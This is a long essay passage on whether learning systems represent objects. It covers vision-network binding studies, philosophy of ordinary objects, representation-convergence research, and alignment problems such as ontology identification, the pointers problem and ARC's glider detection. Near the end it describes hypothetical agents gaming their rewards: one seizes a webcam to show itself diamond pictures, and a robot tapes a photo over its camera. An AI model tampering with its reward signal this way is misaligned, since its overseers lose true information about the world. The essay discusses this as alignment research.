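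Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, examined what the classifier was picking up, using DINOv2, its successor DINOv3 and other networks. If the networks represented whole objects, two patches of one sofa should go together however far apart they are. Instead, the classifier's probability that they belonged together fell with distance. On one collection of photographs, it averaged 0.69 for the closest pairs and 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The formula that fits this decline is

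P(same object) = a × e^(−d/5.5) + 0.43

where d is the distance in patches. The part that depends on distance is down to 37% of its starting value at 5.5 patches and 14% at 11.

Singal's classifier correctly joined 97.5% of pairs of patches on objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects covering 64 or more. It might therefore split a large table in the foreground into regions but keep a distant one whole. It was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, about twice the gap expected from comparing patch similarity alone. It joined a mug and its handle as readily as two patches from anywhere on the mug.

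The grouping that emerges in these networks thus helps to pick out objects, but it falls short of representing an object as one thing. It tends to join nearby parts of an image that are of the same kind, which often but not always belong to the same object. Both studies also used still photographs, so they didn't test whether the networks could follow a chair from one moment to the next.

These findings make it harder to use DINO-WM as an example of success without objects, because its patches already contained some of this information. The same may be true of V-JEPA. Garrido and colleagues measured its prediction errors and suggested that it captures the structure of objects without having to represent them directly. Among the networks that did poorly, MAE, which fills in missing pixels, carried little information about which patches belong together, and VideoMAEv2, which does much the same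 with video, barely detected impossible events. The networks and tests differ, so this is only a hint that the ability to group patches and the ability to detect impossible events go together.

A better test of whether objects are necessary is to remove the object information from a trained network and see what it can no longer do. Li and colleagues came closest to this when they estimated which part of each patch's numbers carried that information and shuffled it among the patches of an image. Accuracy fell from 35.1% to 28.2% at outlining individual objects and from 44.1% to 39.2% at labelling regions by kind. The network also became worse at the task it was trained on. But outlining objects depends on information about objects, so losing that information was certain to reduce accuracy. The shuffling may also have removed other information, and Li and colleagues say they have not shown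 that binding causes better performance. A more revealing test would be to shuffle the object information in DINO-WM and see whether the robot could still push the block.

Gupta reports a case in which the lack of separate objects apparently stops an agent from acting. The agents handle files, and two versions differ only in whether an outside program or the agent chooses the file for each step. When the number of objects rose from 4 to more than 30, the same model still planned its steps perfectly but never selected the right object. A model 220 times larger had the same trouble. Gupta blames the common practice of averaging everything the agent perceives into a single list of numbers.

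A simple example shows how averaging could do this. Suppose four numbers record whether a thing is red, blue, a cup or a plate. A red cup is then (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue plate is (0, 1, 0, 1), so their average is (½, ½, ½, ½). A blue cup and a red plate have the same average. An agent that keeps only the average can detect that there is something red and that there is a cup. It may plan correctly to pick up the red cup and then wash it, but it can't tell whether there is a red cup to pick up.

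Gupta's figures are somewhat uncertain because performance also dropped from 100% with 300 training examples to 0% with 500 or more, and a fault in the training might have caused such an abrupt drop. If averaging is the problem, representing objects is only one way to solve it. Keeping the numbers for each patch separate would also work, because the agent could then check that the red and the cup were in the same place, as with the zebra and its stripes.

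## Whether different minds would find the same objects

Two learners can divide the same scene into different objects, as the cleaning robot and its owner do with the table and six chairs. If the ordinary-object claim is true, a capable agent will end up with roughly the owner's list of objects. Philosophers have long argued that this list is only one of many, though some of their arguments concern what exists and others concern what a mind has to represent. More recently, researchers have measured how similar the internal representations of different neural networks are.

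### Rabbits, incars and trogs

Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean a momentary stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit. Pointing at the animal can't show which of these the speaker means, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part.

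This argument is about what a speaker means, so it bears on what an agent represents. An agent could model a rabbit as a series of brief stages. But to predict where the rabbit will come out from behind a bush, the agent needs a rule that each stage leads to another of about the same size and colour, a short distance away. A chain of stages linked by that rule persists and has properties of its own, so it is effectively an object. Quine's alternatives also all concern the same animal, and none of them combines half a rabbit with half a bush.

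Wentworth and Lorell argue that, in practice, minds mostly converge on the same concepts. Part of their evidence is that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. If each example ruled out half the possible meanings, choosing among a million would take about 20 examples, so a baby must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word. This suggests that babies and their parents divide the world alike, though that is less surprising within one species than it would be between a person and a robot.

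Other philosophers have described objects whose boundaries are in unfamiliar places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ordinary Objects* trace one of them, the "incar", to work by Eli Hirsch in 1976 and 1982. An incar looks just like a car in a garage, but it can't leave the garage. As the car drives out, the incar shrinks to the part still inside and then ceases to exist.

Suppose a language has no word for cars, but has the words "incar" for whatever part of a car is inside a garage and "outcar" for whatever part is outside. When a four-metre car backs out at one metre per second, its speakers say after one second that there is a three-metre incar and a one-metre outcar. After four seconds there is only an outcar. They can describe everything that English speakers can, but to predict what will happen, they need separate rules that the outcar grows exactly as fast as the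 incar shrinks, that the two have the same colour, and that braking one stops the other. An agent that represents the car needs only its position and speed. By the factoring argument, a small agent therefore has a good reason to represent cars instead, even if incars exist.

That reason depends on what the agent models. An extractor fan that clears exhaust fumes from the garage doesn't need to track a car once it has left. If the fan's controller models only the garage, its model will contain incars but no cars, and the fan will still work well.

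Korman (2020), in *Objects*, a summary of his book of that name, gives two more examples. A "trog" consists of a dog and a tree trunk. The factoring argument again favours tracking the two separately, at least when the dog isn't tied to the tree. A "gollyswoggle" is a piece of clay that ceases to exist if its shape changes at all. An agent that tracked gollyswoggles would have to start a new record whenever the clay changed shape. That would be absurd for most purposes, but a locksmith treats keys in much the same way, because filing half a millimetre off a key can stop it opening its lock.

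### Whether there are any tables

Korman believes in ordinary objects such as dogs and tables but not in strange ones such as trogs and incars, a position he calls conservatism. His opponents are permissivists, who accept the strange objects too, and eliminativists, who deny the ordinary ones. Some are drawn to permissivism because accepting only the ordinary objects seems intolerably arbitrary, according to PhilPapers' *permissive conceptions of material objects*. Welchance reports in *How Perceptual Experience Bears on the Metaphysics of Ordinary Objects* that metaphysicians almost uniformly reject views like Korman's, mostly as parochial.

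The dispute over permissivism is about what exists, and an agent could accept either side without changing its world model. One form of permissivism holds that any collection of things makes up a further thing, so a kitchen with 40 separate items would contain about 1.1 trillion objects. A small agent can't represent them all and must choose which to include. It can include tables because they are useful, without claiming that they are the only objects there.

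Permissivists press Korman with ordinary objects that seem to resemble the strange ones he rejects. An island supposedly ceases to exist when the tide covers it, so it is rather like an incar. The Supreme Court is a scattered object, like a trog. In each case, Korman looks for a difference that matters to what exists. An agent's question about what to represent is easier. A ship's pilot who stopped representing the island at high tide would run aground on the submerged rock, so the pilot needs to keep representing the rock. A lawyer needs to represent the court as a unit because its rulings depend on all its members together, wherever they are.

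Even a robot that accepted eliminativism, which seems to challenge the existence of tables more directly, would have to steer around what we call tables. Peter van Inwagen holds that there are no tables, only particles arranged tablewise, although he accepts that living things exist. Such an arrangement would look and weigh the same as a table, and the robot could store its position in the same 12 numbers.

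The robot would also have trouble describing the arrangement without treating it as an object. Bagwell (2021), in *Eliminativism and Evolutionary Debunking*, argues that scientific theories make statements about composite things that persist, and that talk of mere collections of particles can't express these statements. A table that gets a new leg, for example, persists but no longer consists of the same particles. Bagwell thinks an eliminativist must either add a strange new relation throughout the theory or speak of arrangements that have the characteristic features of composite objects. An agent that does the latter has a table in its model. Van Inwagen's view therefore barely weakens the ordinary-object claim.

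Terence Horgan and Matjaž Potrč go further than van Inwagen. Ross (2023) explains in *A flexible, sloppy blob?* that they think ordinary objects have vague boundaries, that nothing in the world itself can be vague, and that the simplest conclusion is that only one thing exists, the whole universe. But they also think that "There are 8 chairs around the dining room table" can be true in everyday speech. Korman instead accepts that a desk has vague boundaries. A robot can leave the matter open too, because it doesn't have to decide which molecules belong to the varnish and which to the air.

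The debunking argument is more relevant to agents. *Debunking Perceptual Beliefs about Ordinary Objects* describes debunking arguments as attempts to show that beliefs lack an appropriate connection with their subject matter. For tables, the argument is that people believe in them because of human biology and culture, which had no connection with the facts about which objects exist. If so, the belief is no evidence that tables exist.

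People who believe that tables exist can reply that evolution would have favoured accurate beliefs about objects. Korman (2017), in *Debunking Arguments in Metaethics and Metaphysics*, thinks this reply fails, because the beliefs would be useful whether or not they were accurate. An animal that runs away from atoms arranged lionwise will survive even if the atoms don't make up a lion.

The debunking argument draws a conclusion about what exists, but it assumes that a different biology or culture would have given people different objects. If that assumption is true, the ordinary-object claim is doubtful whether or not tables exist. Philosophers seldom offer much evidence for it. The point about lions suggests that it is false for some objects, because any prey animal benefits from treating a set of atoms that runs, bites and sleeps together as one thing. It is less clear that the assumption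 is false for tables. A woodworm lives in a table and eats it, and the difference between the table and a chair touching it may not matter to the woodworm.

Korman's own answer is that the way the world divides into objects influences how people divide it, which he calls "apprehension". In his book he argued that nothing else could block the debunking argument. By 2020 he thought he should have spent more time on the argument's weaknesses, although he suspected that somebody might find a better version. *Un-debunking ordinary objects with the help of predictive processing* (Gładziejewski, 2021) instead uses the origin of beliefs to support the reality of ordinary objects. It starts from the theory that perception is approximate Bayesian inference, in which the brain works out what probably caused its sensations. If apprehension or something like it is real, minds that live among the same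 objects have a common reason to recognise them.

### Patterns that save work

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) uses the Game of Life to link a pattern's reality to how much the pattern shortens a description of the world. On this view, ordinary objects can be real even if they don't appear in physics.

Recognising objects can greatly reduce the memory and computation an observer needs. Suppose a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares is empty except for a single glider. Listing every square takes a million bits. Describing the glider takes about 24, with 20 for its position and four for which of its 16 possible forms it is in. A glider moves one square diagonally every four steps, so an observer can find its position 400 steps later by shifting each coordinate by 100. An observer who didn't recognise gliders would have to update a million squares 400 times.

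The rules of the Game of Life refer only to squares, but any observer with limited time could save effort by tracking gliders, so the saving is a fact about the grid. This is the best reason to expect different minds to find some of the same objects, but it doesn't show that only one set of patterns is worth having. If two gliders travel side by side, an observer can save a few more bits by treating the pair as one object, but will have to split it if another pattern hits one of them. Which choice is better depends on how often such collisions happen and how serious a mistake would be.

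James Ladyman and Don Ross also accept that there are stones, tables and chairs without treating them as fundamental. As Ross describes it, their 2007 book argues that modern physics has removed objects from its most general laws. Particles are disturbances in fields, and entangled particles lack the individuality that philosophers have traditionally expected of an object. But Ladyman and Ross reject the idea that every other science reduces to physics. On this view, an agent has no reason to drop tables from its model just because they are missing from the basic equations.

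The AI researcher Brian Cantwell Smith asked when it is useful for an agent to represent the world as objects. Ross explains Smith's answer with two imaginary worlds. In one, everything is connected like tightly meshed gears, so any change instantly affects everything else. In the other, nothing is connected this tightly, and every quantity varies smoothly from place to place. Smith thinks an agent would have no use for objects in either world, because it could learn everything useful from the general laws. Objects help in a world like ours, where some changes spread and others die out.

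Ross gives the example of a pizzeria in Cork. If it raises its prices, other takeaways nearby may respond, but clothes shops in Dublin will barely be affected, and nobody in Cape Town will be. An investor can therefore treat fast food in Cork as one thing. But the prices of expensive seaside houses in Cork do influence the prices of similar houses in Cape Town, so the investor has to group pizzas by place and houses by type. The world limits which groupings will work, but no single way of grouping works for everything the investor wants to predict.

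Smith also warned about what he called an inscription error. A program may reliably respond to faces because its designers built in certain constraints. The designers then say that it recognises faces, although they may be the only ones with a concept of a face. Anyone who uses pictures that people have labelled "table" to look for a representation of tables inside a neural network could make the same mistake.

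### Comparing networks by their neighbours

One way to avoid using human labels is to compare two networks with each other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that different neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are like different shadows of the same world, so networks trained on either should come to represent that world in the same way.

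Their main measure compares neighbours. Suppose a collection contains 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each with a caption. For each picture, a vision network finds the ten others it represents as most similar. A language network, given only the captions, does the same for that picture's caption. The score is the proportion of the ten that appear in both sets, matching pictures to their captions, averaged over the collection.

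Huh and colleagues found that better language models generally had representations more similar to those of vision models. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike. They explain this partly by arguing that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so networks that perform more tasks have less room to differ. Similarly, a wider range of tasks left fewer value-equivalent models.

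Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that size alone can raise the similarity scores between two networks. On some measures, wider networks score higher even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare. Networks with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs, while networks with 40 and 80 layers have 3,200. If researchers report only the best match, the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

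To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, calculated how high the scores could go by chance, and counted only similarity above that level. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities in a collection. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on how close they are.

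*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond immediate neighbours. The researchers connected all the samples in each network's representation with the shortest possible set of links, then counted how many links two networks shared. Larger networks generally shared more, even after a correction for chance, but this trend flattened when the networks also had to agree on distances.

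Distances were compared at three levels of strictness, and even the middle one was very demanding. If the length of a link differs by 1% between two networks, it counts as only 0.37 of a full match, and a 10% difference counts for almost nothing. So the low scores on distance are not surprising. The flattening is more informative, because it means that larger networks had little or no advantage by that standard.

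Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain these differences by ranking the measures from weaker to stronger. Huh and colleagues hypothesize the strongest kind of agreement, but their evidence comes from shared neighbours, one of the weaker measures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but objects to the reference to Plato. It argues that the statistical model of reality that Huh and colleagues describe isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it.

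### The same cars in a different order

Two networks may easily share neighbours when there are few to choose from. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a red sports car might be the only other car. Both networks will then match the two cars, whichever features of cars each network weights most. In a collection of a million, the vision network may match the sports car to a car in the same pose, while the language network matches its caption to one about the same model of car.

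Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection. With 1,024 pictures, DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama scored 0.135, meaning they shared between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours on average. By chance, they would share about a tenth of a neighbour. With 15 million pictures, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of networks that both worked with pictures, or both with text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection hadn't made agreement impossible.

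When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours with the size of the collection, to 150,000 out of 15 million, agreement between the picture and text networks stayed steady. The networks agree on large groups of similar things but arrange the things within each group differently. With a million pictures, better language models agreed more with the picture networks when the researchers counted the nearest 1% as neighbours, but not when they counted only the nearest ten.

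They then used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes that people had chosen. They averaged the photographs in each class and compared how the networks ranked the distances between classes. The correlation between vision and language was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision networks. When they compared the distances between all the individual photographs, vision and language agreed only 51–58% as much as vision networks agreed with one another. Longer captions helped at first, but the gain stopped after 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't fully explain the difference.

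Koepke and colleagues compare this with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that every animal lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's world consists of differences in warmth, and a bat's consists of echoes. The worlds of vision and language models seem to overlap in their broad categories.

That is some support for the idea that different learners find roughly the categories people use. Huh and colleagues also cite experiments in which networks' ratings of image similarity resembled people's, even when the networks had been trained for something else. But this evidence is about categories of pictures, not individual objects. To compare a picture with a caption, researchers usually reduce each to a single list of numbers. Following the original study, Gröger and colleagues did this for captions by averaging over their words. Averaging can remove the information about which property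 belongs to which thing, as it did with the red cup and the blue plate.

Two networks could agree perfectly about which scenes are neighbours and still divide those scenes into different objects. One might represent a table and its six chairs as a single thing and the other as seven things, while both place the picture closer to other dining rooms than to bathrooms. The scores compare whole scenes, so they don't test the ordinary-object claim, which is about how an agent divides each scene.

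### Human words and pictures

Another problem is that people produced the networks' training data. They wrote the captions, and people mostly name the things they recognise. They also took the photographs, usually with the thing that interested them in the middle. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, which learns from pictures and captions together, agreed more closely with language models than vision networks trained without captions did. So two networks may agree because the world leads them to the same categories, or because they learned from people who already had those categories. Koepke and colleagues think broad agreement is to be expected from overlapping internet data.

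Ross reports Dennett's point that nobody works out from scratch what kinds of things there are, because evolution and culture supply most of our categories. Networks trained on human material may inherit these categories without needing them.

Networks can also be alike because of their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models, whose weights are random, had an average CKA score of 0.864 when compared with one another, and that the score was 0.612 after training. The untrained models had learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must have come from their design and from being given the same inputs. Gröger and colleagues also found that size inflates CKA scores, which is another reason not to read a high score as evidence of shared knowledge.

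A clean test would use learners that share a world but have no human descriptions of it. One robot might explore a set of rooms by touch and another by echoes, with no captions, labels or photographs taken by people. The robots should have different network designs, and the researchers should include untrained copies to measure how much similarity comes from the design. The robots should also have different goals, because two robots that both have to seat guests may represent chairs for that reason alone. If a robot that only mops also represented the chairs as separate objects, that would be much stronger evidence that different minds find the same objects.

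The robots would have to act as well as watch. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied convergence in models that predict the effects of actions. It recommends stitching, which connects part of one network to part of another to test whether they work together. If the echo robot could plan a route around a table using a simple translation of the touch robot's information about it, that would be better evidence than a similarity score.

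Researchers would also need to compare the robots' objects directly. They could choose ten points on the table and ten on each of the six chairs, then check whether each robot treats each pair of points as parts of one object. A robot that represents seven objects would group together 315 of the 2,415 pairs, while one that represents a single obstacle would group them all together, so the two would agree on only 13% of pairs. This disagreement would be mild, because the second robot could get the first one's objects by dividing its own. It would be worse for the ordinary-object claim if one robot grouped the table's left half with three chairs and its right half with the other three. Neither that robot nor the one with seven objects could then get the other's objects just by dividing its own or just by combining them.

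## Goals and oversight as reasons to want objects

A robot that treats a table and six chairs as one obstacle may predict the room as well as its owner does, but it will have trouble if the owner asks it to keep the chairs dry. Demski and Garrabrant argue that everything people value, such as these chairs, exists only in high-level models. Someone who learns that matter consists of quantum fields can still love the same friends and want the same furniture, because those values never depended on a theory of atoms.

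A programmer has to specify two things that people handle without thinking: how an agent's goal refers to its model, and what should happen to the goal when the model changes. The first step is ontology identification, which means finding the part of the model that the goal refers to. The usual example is an agent whose goal is to make diamonds.

### Counting carbon atoms

Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* sets the task of writing a program that would turn as much matter as possible into diamond if it ran on an impossibly large computer. Diamond is a convenient goal because, unlike happiness, it seems to have an exact definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The program must maximise the total time carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

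The programmers could still be wrong about what diamonds ultimately consist of, or they could be right but not know how the agent's model represents diamonds. AIXI-tl had this second problem, because nobody knew how to search its programs for diamonds. If the programmers instead asked it for pictures of diamonds, it could take control of the webcam and show itself pictures.

In his article on Arbital, Yudkowsky tries to fix this with an imaginary agent called AIXI-atomic. It considers only hypotheses that simulate universes of classical atoms in a single shared format. Each carbon atom appears as the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. A program measures the diamond in any possible future by counting the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

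Experiments would soon give AIXI-atomic evidence of nuclei and quantum effects. A person would conclude that carbon atoms had nuclei with six protons all along. AIXI-atomic can't conclude this, because all its hypotheses are about classical atoms. The simplest one that fits the evidence is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe outside that computer. Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious what the agent would do, but there is no reason to expect diamonds.

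The agent could instead adopt the new physics and redefine its goal to match. Yudkowsky calls this utility rebinding and says nobody has proposed a formula for it. Part of the difficulty is that a new model can introduce cases the old goal didn't cover. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon. Yudkowsky compares this to asking how much to care about chimpanzees. People who value persons may learn that human minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of those parts, but they can't work out what to value from further facts about brains.

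Another proposal would require the agent to state its hypotheses in a language of objects, causes and categories. The best hypothesis might then already contain diamond as, say, category 803,844, and a program could find that category by searching for the right structure. This design puts objects in the model so that people can attach a goal to them. But any language rich enough to describe every possible world can also describe a computer that simulates the world in some other format. If that were the simplest hypothesis, diamond would be as hard to find as before.

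The programmers could also show the agent labelled photographs and define diamond as whatever caused them. A photograph has many causes, including the camera, so the agent would have to ask the programmers which one they meant, and to do so it must find them in its model. If it represents them as arrangements of atoms, it may lose track of them when it loses track of diamond. Yudkowsky also describes a problem he credits to Christiano, another alignment researcher. A very advanced agent might decide that a distant superintelligence was probably simulating it. The most likely cause of its photographs would then be whatever that superintelligence chose.

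One commenter thought the whole problem was an artifact of the example. The commenter argued that the agent could find programmers in a new physical theory by the same method it first used to learn what "programmer" meant. With the diamond example, people are tempted to write out a model of the world and point to diamond in it, which everyone agrees won't work for real goals. This is a good objection to fixing the agent's objects by hand, but the agent still needs to learn a concept of diamond that applies when its physical theory changes. The commenter accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world was a real problem.

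Yudkowsky expects a realistic agent to meet the problem long before it discovers new physics, when it finds a more efficient way to represent something it already knows about. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that ontology identification is a group of problems of varying difficulty, many of which concern how finely a model divides the world.

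### Four places become five

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) works out a solution to a small ontological crisis. An agent has such a crisis when it changes its model of the world and it is no longer clear what its goal refers to in the new model. For example, an agent's goal might be to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model without atoms, it cannot tell which states have the right temperature.

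De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then makes an observation, with probabilities that depend on the new state. The old and new models have different states but the same actions and observations.

The agent's goal gives a value to each state of the old model. To extend the goal to the new model, de Blanc looks for a translation φ that gives, for each new state s, the probability that it corresponds to each old state t. The value of a new state is then an average over the old ones:

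V_new(s) = sum over t of φ(t | s) × V_old(t)

To find φ, he pairs it with a translation in the opposite direction. A program takes a state of the new model, translates it into the old model, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates that result back. This should match the new model's direct prediction. The program does the same starting from the old model, and also checks that corresponding states lead to the same observations. It adds up the mismatches, measured by KL divergence, and keeps making small changes to both translations until no small change reduces the total.

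De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five.

The program found different translations depending on its random starting point. The best of ten runs matched the two ends of the new five places with the two ends of the old four, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle place corresponded to the old second place with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The new right end is therefore worth 1 and every other place 0, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four old places, the same translation would have made the new fourth place worth 1 and the new middle place worth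 0.496.

De Blanc observes that the agent can translate from one model to the other and back with little loss. This is fair for the old four-place model, whose second place maps back to itself about 85% of the time. But the new model's middle place maps back to itself only 28% of the time, because the old model has no corresponding place.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it needs too much computation for large models. In the earlier example of a room with ten things that can each be in 20 states, each model would have about 10^13 joint states, so φ would be a table of about 10^26 entries. If both models represented the ten things separately, and the agent knew which corresponded to which, ten tables of 400 entries would be enough. Factoring therefore helps an agent translate its goals for the same reason that it helps with prediction. De Blanc leaves the translation of larger, structured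 models to others.

Also, the procedure can match states only by what they do. Suppose a sealed box contains either diamond or glass, every action affects the two alike, and no observation distinguishes them. A translation that swaps diamond and glass then scores exactly as well as the correct one, so the procedure can't determine which is correct.

Still, the corridor example suggests that an agent doesn't need objects to have a goal. Each place in the corridor is a whole state of the world, like one of the lift controller's numbered situations. The agent has a goal about the world and keeps it when it changes its model, without representing any objects.

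### Keeping the old model

The commenter on *Embedded World-Models* who described separate models for families, organisations and ideologies suggested a simpler way to handle changing models. An agent could always keep the model in which its values were first defined and add new models alongside it.

The agent in the corridor could do this by judging outcomes with the four-place model and making predictions with the five-place one. From the left end, the old model predicts that three steps will take it to the right end. After three steps the agent sees neither end, which the old model gave zero probability. The agent therefore can't predict its own progress with the old model, so it has to predict with the new one and use φ again to work out which old place each prediction corresponds to. Keeping the old model preserves the definition of the goal, but the agent still needs the translation.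 AIXI-atomic shows what can go wrong when an agent keeps its old model and has to treat it as the literal truth.

A better version appears in a review posted under *The Pointers Problem*, an essay about what people's values refer to. The reviewer gives the agent's values their own fixed but incomplete model, using sets of probability distributions as Kosoy and Appel do. Each hypothesis about the world must include an interpretation that maps each of its states to a state of the value model without violating that model's constraints.

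For the corridor, the value model could have just two states, "at the right end" and "elsewhere". In this model, moving right from the end leaves the agent there, and moving right from elsewhere may or may not take it to the end. Corridors with four, five or 500 places all fit, so learning the true length never affects the goal. The old model still works because it contains so little that could turn out to be wrong, and its small size also suits an agent with little memory.

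It could still fail if the corridor turned out to be a ring, because an agent that started elsewhere could never count any place as the right end and would have nothing to aim for. The reviewer also leaves open what an agent should expect to learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations but may differ about the things it values, as with the sealed box.

### Valuing what one never sees

That box is an example of what Wentworth calls the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, he points out that people mostly value latent variables in their own models. They infer trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches their eyes, and they care about how these things really are. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even though they will never find out whether the friend is.

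But a person's latent variables may not correspond to anything. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, a variable in one model corresponds to in the world or in another model, and to say what "corresponds" means. Without a solution, an AI trying to help a person must either use the person's model and make worse predictions than it could, or use its own model, which may not contain the things the person values.

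Asking the person doesn't solve this. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but none of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. When the pictures include mass graves, usually from news reports, the person ranks the world lower. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news.

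In a later review of his own essay, Wentworth explains how an agent smaller than the world can have values that extend to all of it. The agent only has to work out which option makes the world better, not how good the world is. If the total value is f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) and so on, and a decision affects only X₃, the agent needs to compare only the values of f(X₃). A person can care about a stranger in Mumbai without thinking about that stranger, because almost nothing the person does has a predictable effect there. So an agent can value the whole world and model only part of it, as the reader under *Embedded World-Models* suggested, as long as that part includes whatever its choices affect.

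Wentworth expects some latent variables to correspond to real patterns. Even an alien, for example, could notice that examining one tree reveals something about other trees. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents natural latents as a first answer to the question of when variables like these translate from one model to another.

Values about particular things most clearly require objects. A person who lends someone a chair that belonged to a grandparent wants that chair back, and an identical one from a shop won't do. An agent that has to return it must keep track of that chair through time, even when another looks the same. Most people would be even less willing to accept a replacement for a friend. The diamond maximizer isn't a good example of such values, because its goal is a total amount of diamond. One huge diamond or a trillion small ones would satisfy it almost equally well, so it never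 has to keep track of any single diamond.

### Finding the glider

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies how people could find out what an AI system knows. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes scientists who watch Conway's Game of Life through two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its square is on, which happens on about 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A about once in a million steps, but this happens about once in 10,000. The scientists suspect that something travels from A to B. They call it a glider, but don't know what it looks like.

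The scientists train a model that predicts the sensor readings well. The model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the squares on, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs what the sensors would report. Every glider is somewhere in that grid, but the model represents only squares. The scientists don't know which squares to look at, so they can't tell whether a given pair of readings came from a glider or a coincidence.

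ARC proposes to search for the reason the model produces the pattern so often. Treating every square as independent can't explain it. A better explanation adds that the five squares of a glider sometimes appear by chance at the start, that nothing gets in their way, and that the rules then carry the glider past both sensors. On this explanation, the pattern should appear on about 0.004% of steps, 40 times the rate expected from coincidence. To judge a new pair of readings, a program could check whether those events happened in the model.

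One difficulty is that other patterns may occasionally trigger both sensors, so the scientists might accept only explanations that cover, say, 99.9% of the connection between A and B, and distrust any new case that one of these explanations leaves out. But they would then also distrust a real glider with an unusual origin, such as one from a "gun" that produces gliders repeatedly. ARC hopes to deal with this by looking for the latest common cause of the two readings, but isn't sure that the idea works. Another difficulty is that an explanation could include an irrelevant condition, such as one faraway square being off, that nearly always held in the training data but doesn't hold in the new case. Unless ARC finds a way to exclude such explanations, every new case will look suspicious.

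The same method would identify a strawberry as the usual reason that a certain shape, colour, flavour and set of seeds occur together. A laboratory imitation wouldn't count and, surprisingly, neither would an atom-for-atom copy, because its properties came from a copying machine instead of from growing. The post defends this by comparing it to a person who asks an AI for transport and doesn't want to be killed and replaced by a perfect copy at the destination. That seems right for people, but most cooks would be happy to use the copied strawberry. A method could therefore find something stable in a model that isn't quite the object people had in mind.

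ARC's model simulates the entire grid, which a small agent couldn't do. A small agent could predict the connection between the sensors with one rule, that B has a 10% chance of firing 100 steps after A does. Its model would contain no gliders, so explaining the rule wouldn't lead the scientists to one. If the agent had to predict thousands of sensors all over the grid, it would have a good reason to track gliders, because that would save memory. What people can find in an agent's model therefore depends partly on how much the agent had to predict.

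### Aiming at the signal

An agent avoids all these problems if its goal concerns only what it receives. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. The paper studies a more general class of goals for agents like AIXI, defined on the history of what the agent has done and observed. A goal of this kind doesn't need objects, and it never needs translating because, as De Blanc notes, the possible sequences of observations stay the same when an agent changes its model.

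De Blanc nevertheless finds this unsatisfactory, because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects. If a robot has to keep a chair dry, its owner might reward it whenever its camera shows a dry chair. An umbrella would keep the chair dry nine times in ten. If the robot taped a photograph of a dry chair over the lens, the camera would always show a dry chair, but the real one would stay dry only half the time. A robot that maximises the reward will choose the photograph. Alexei couldn't do the same with his game, because his screen isn't part of it, but an embedded agent's camera is in the same room as the chair.

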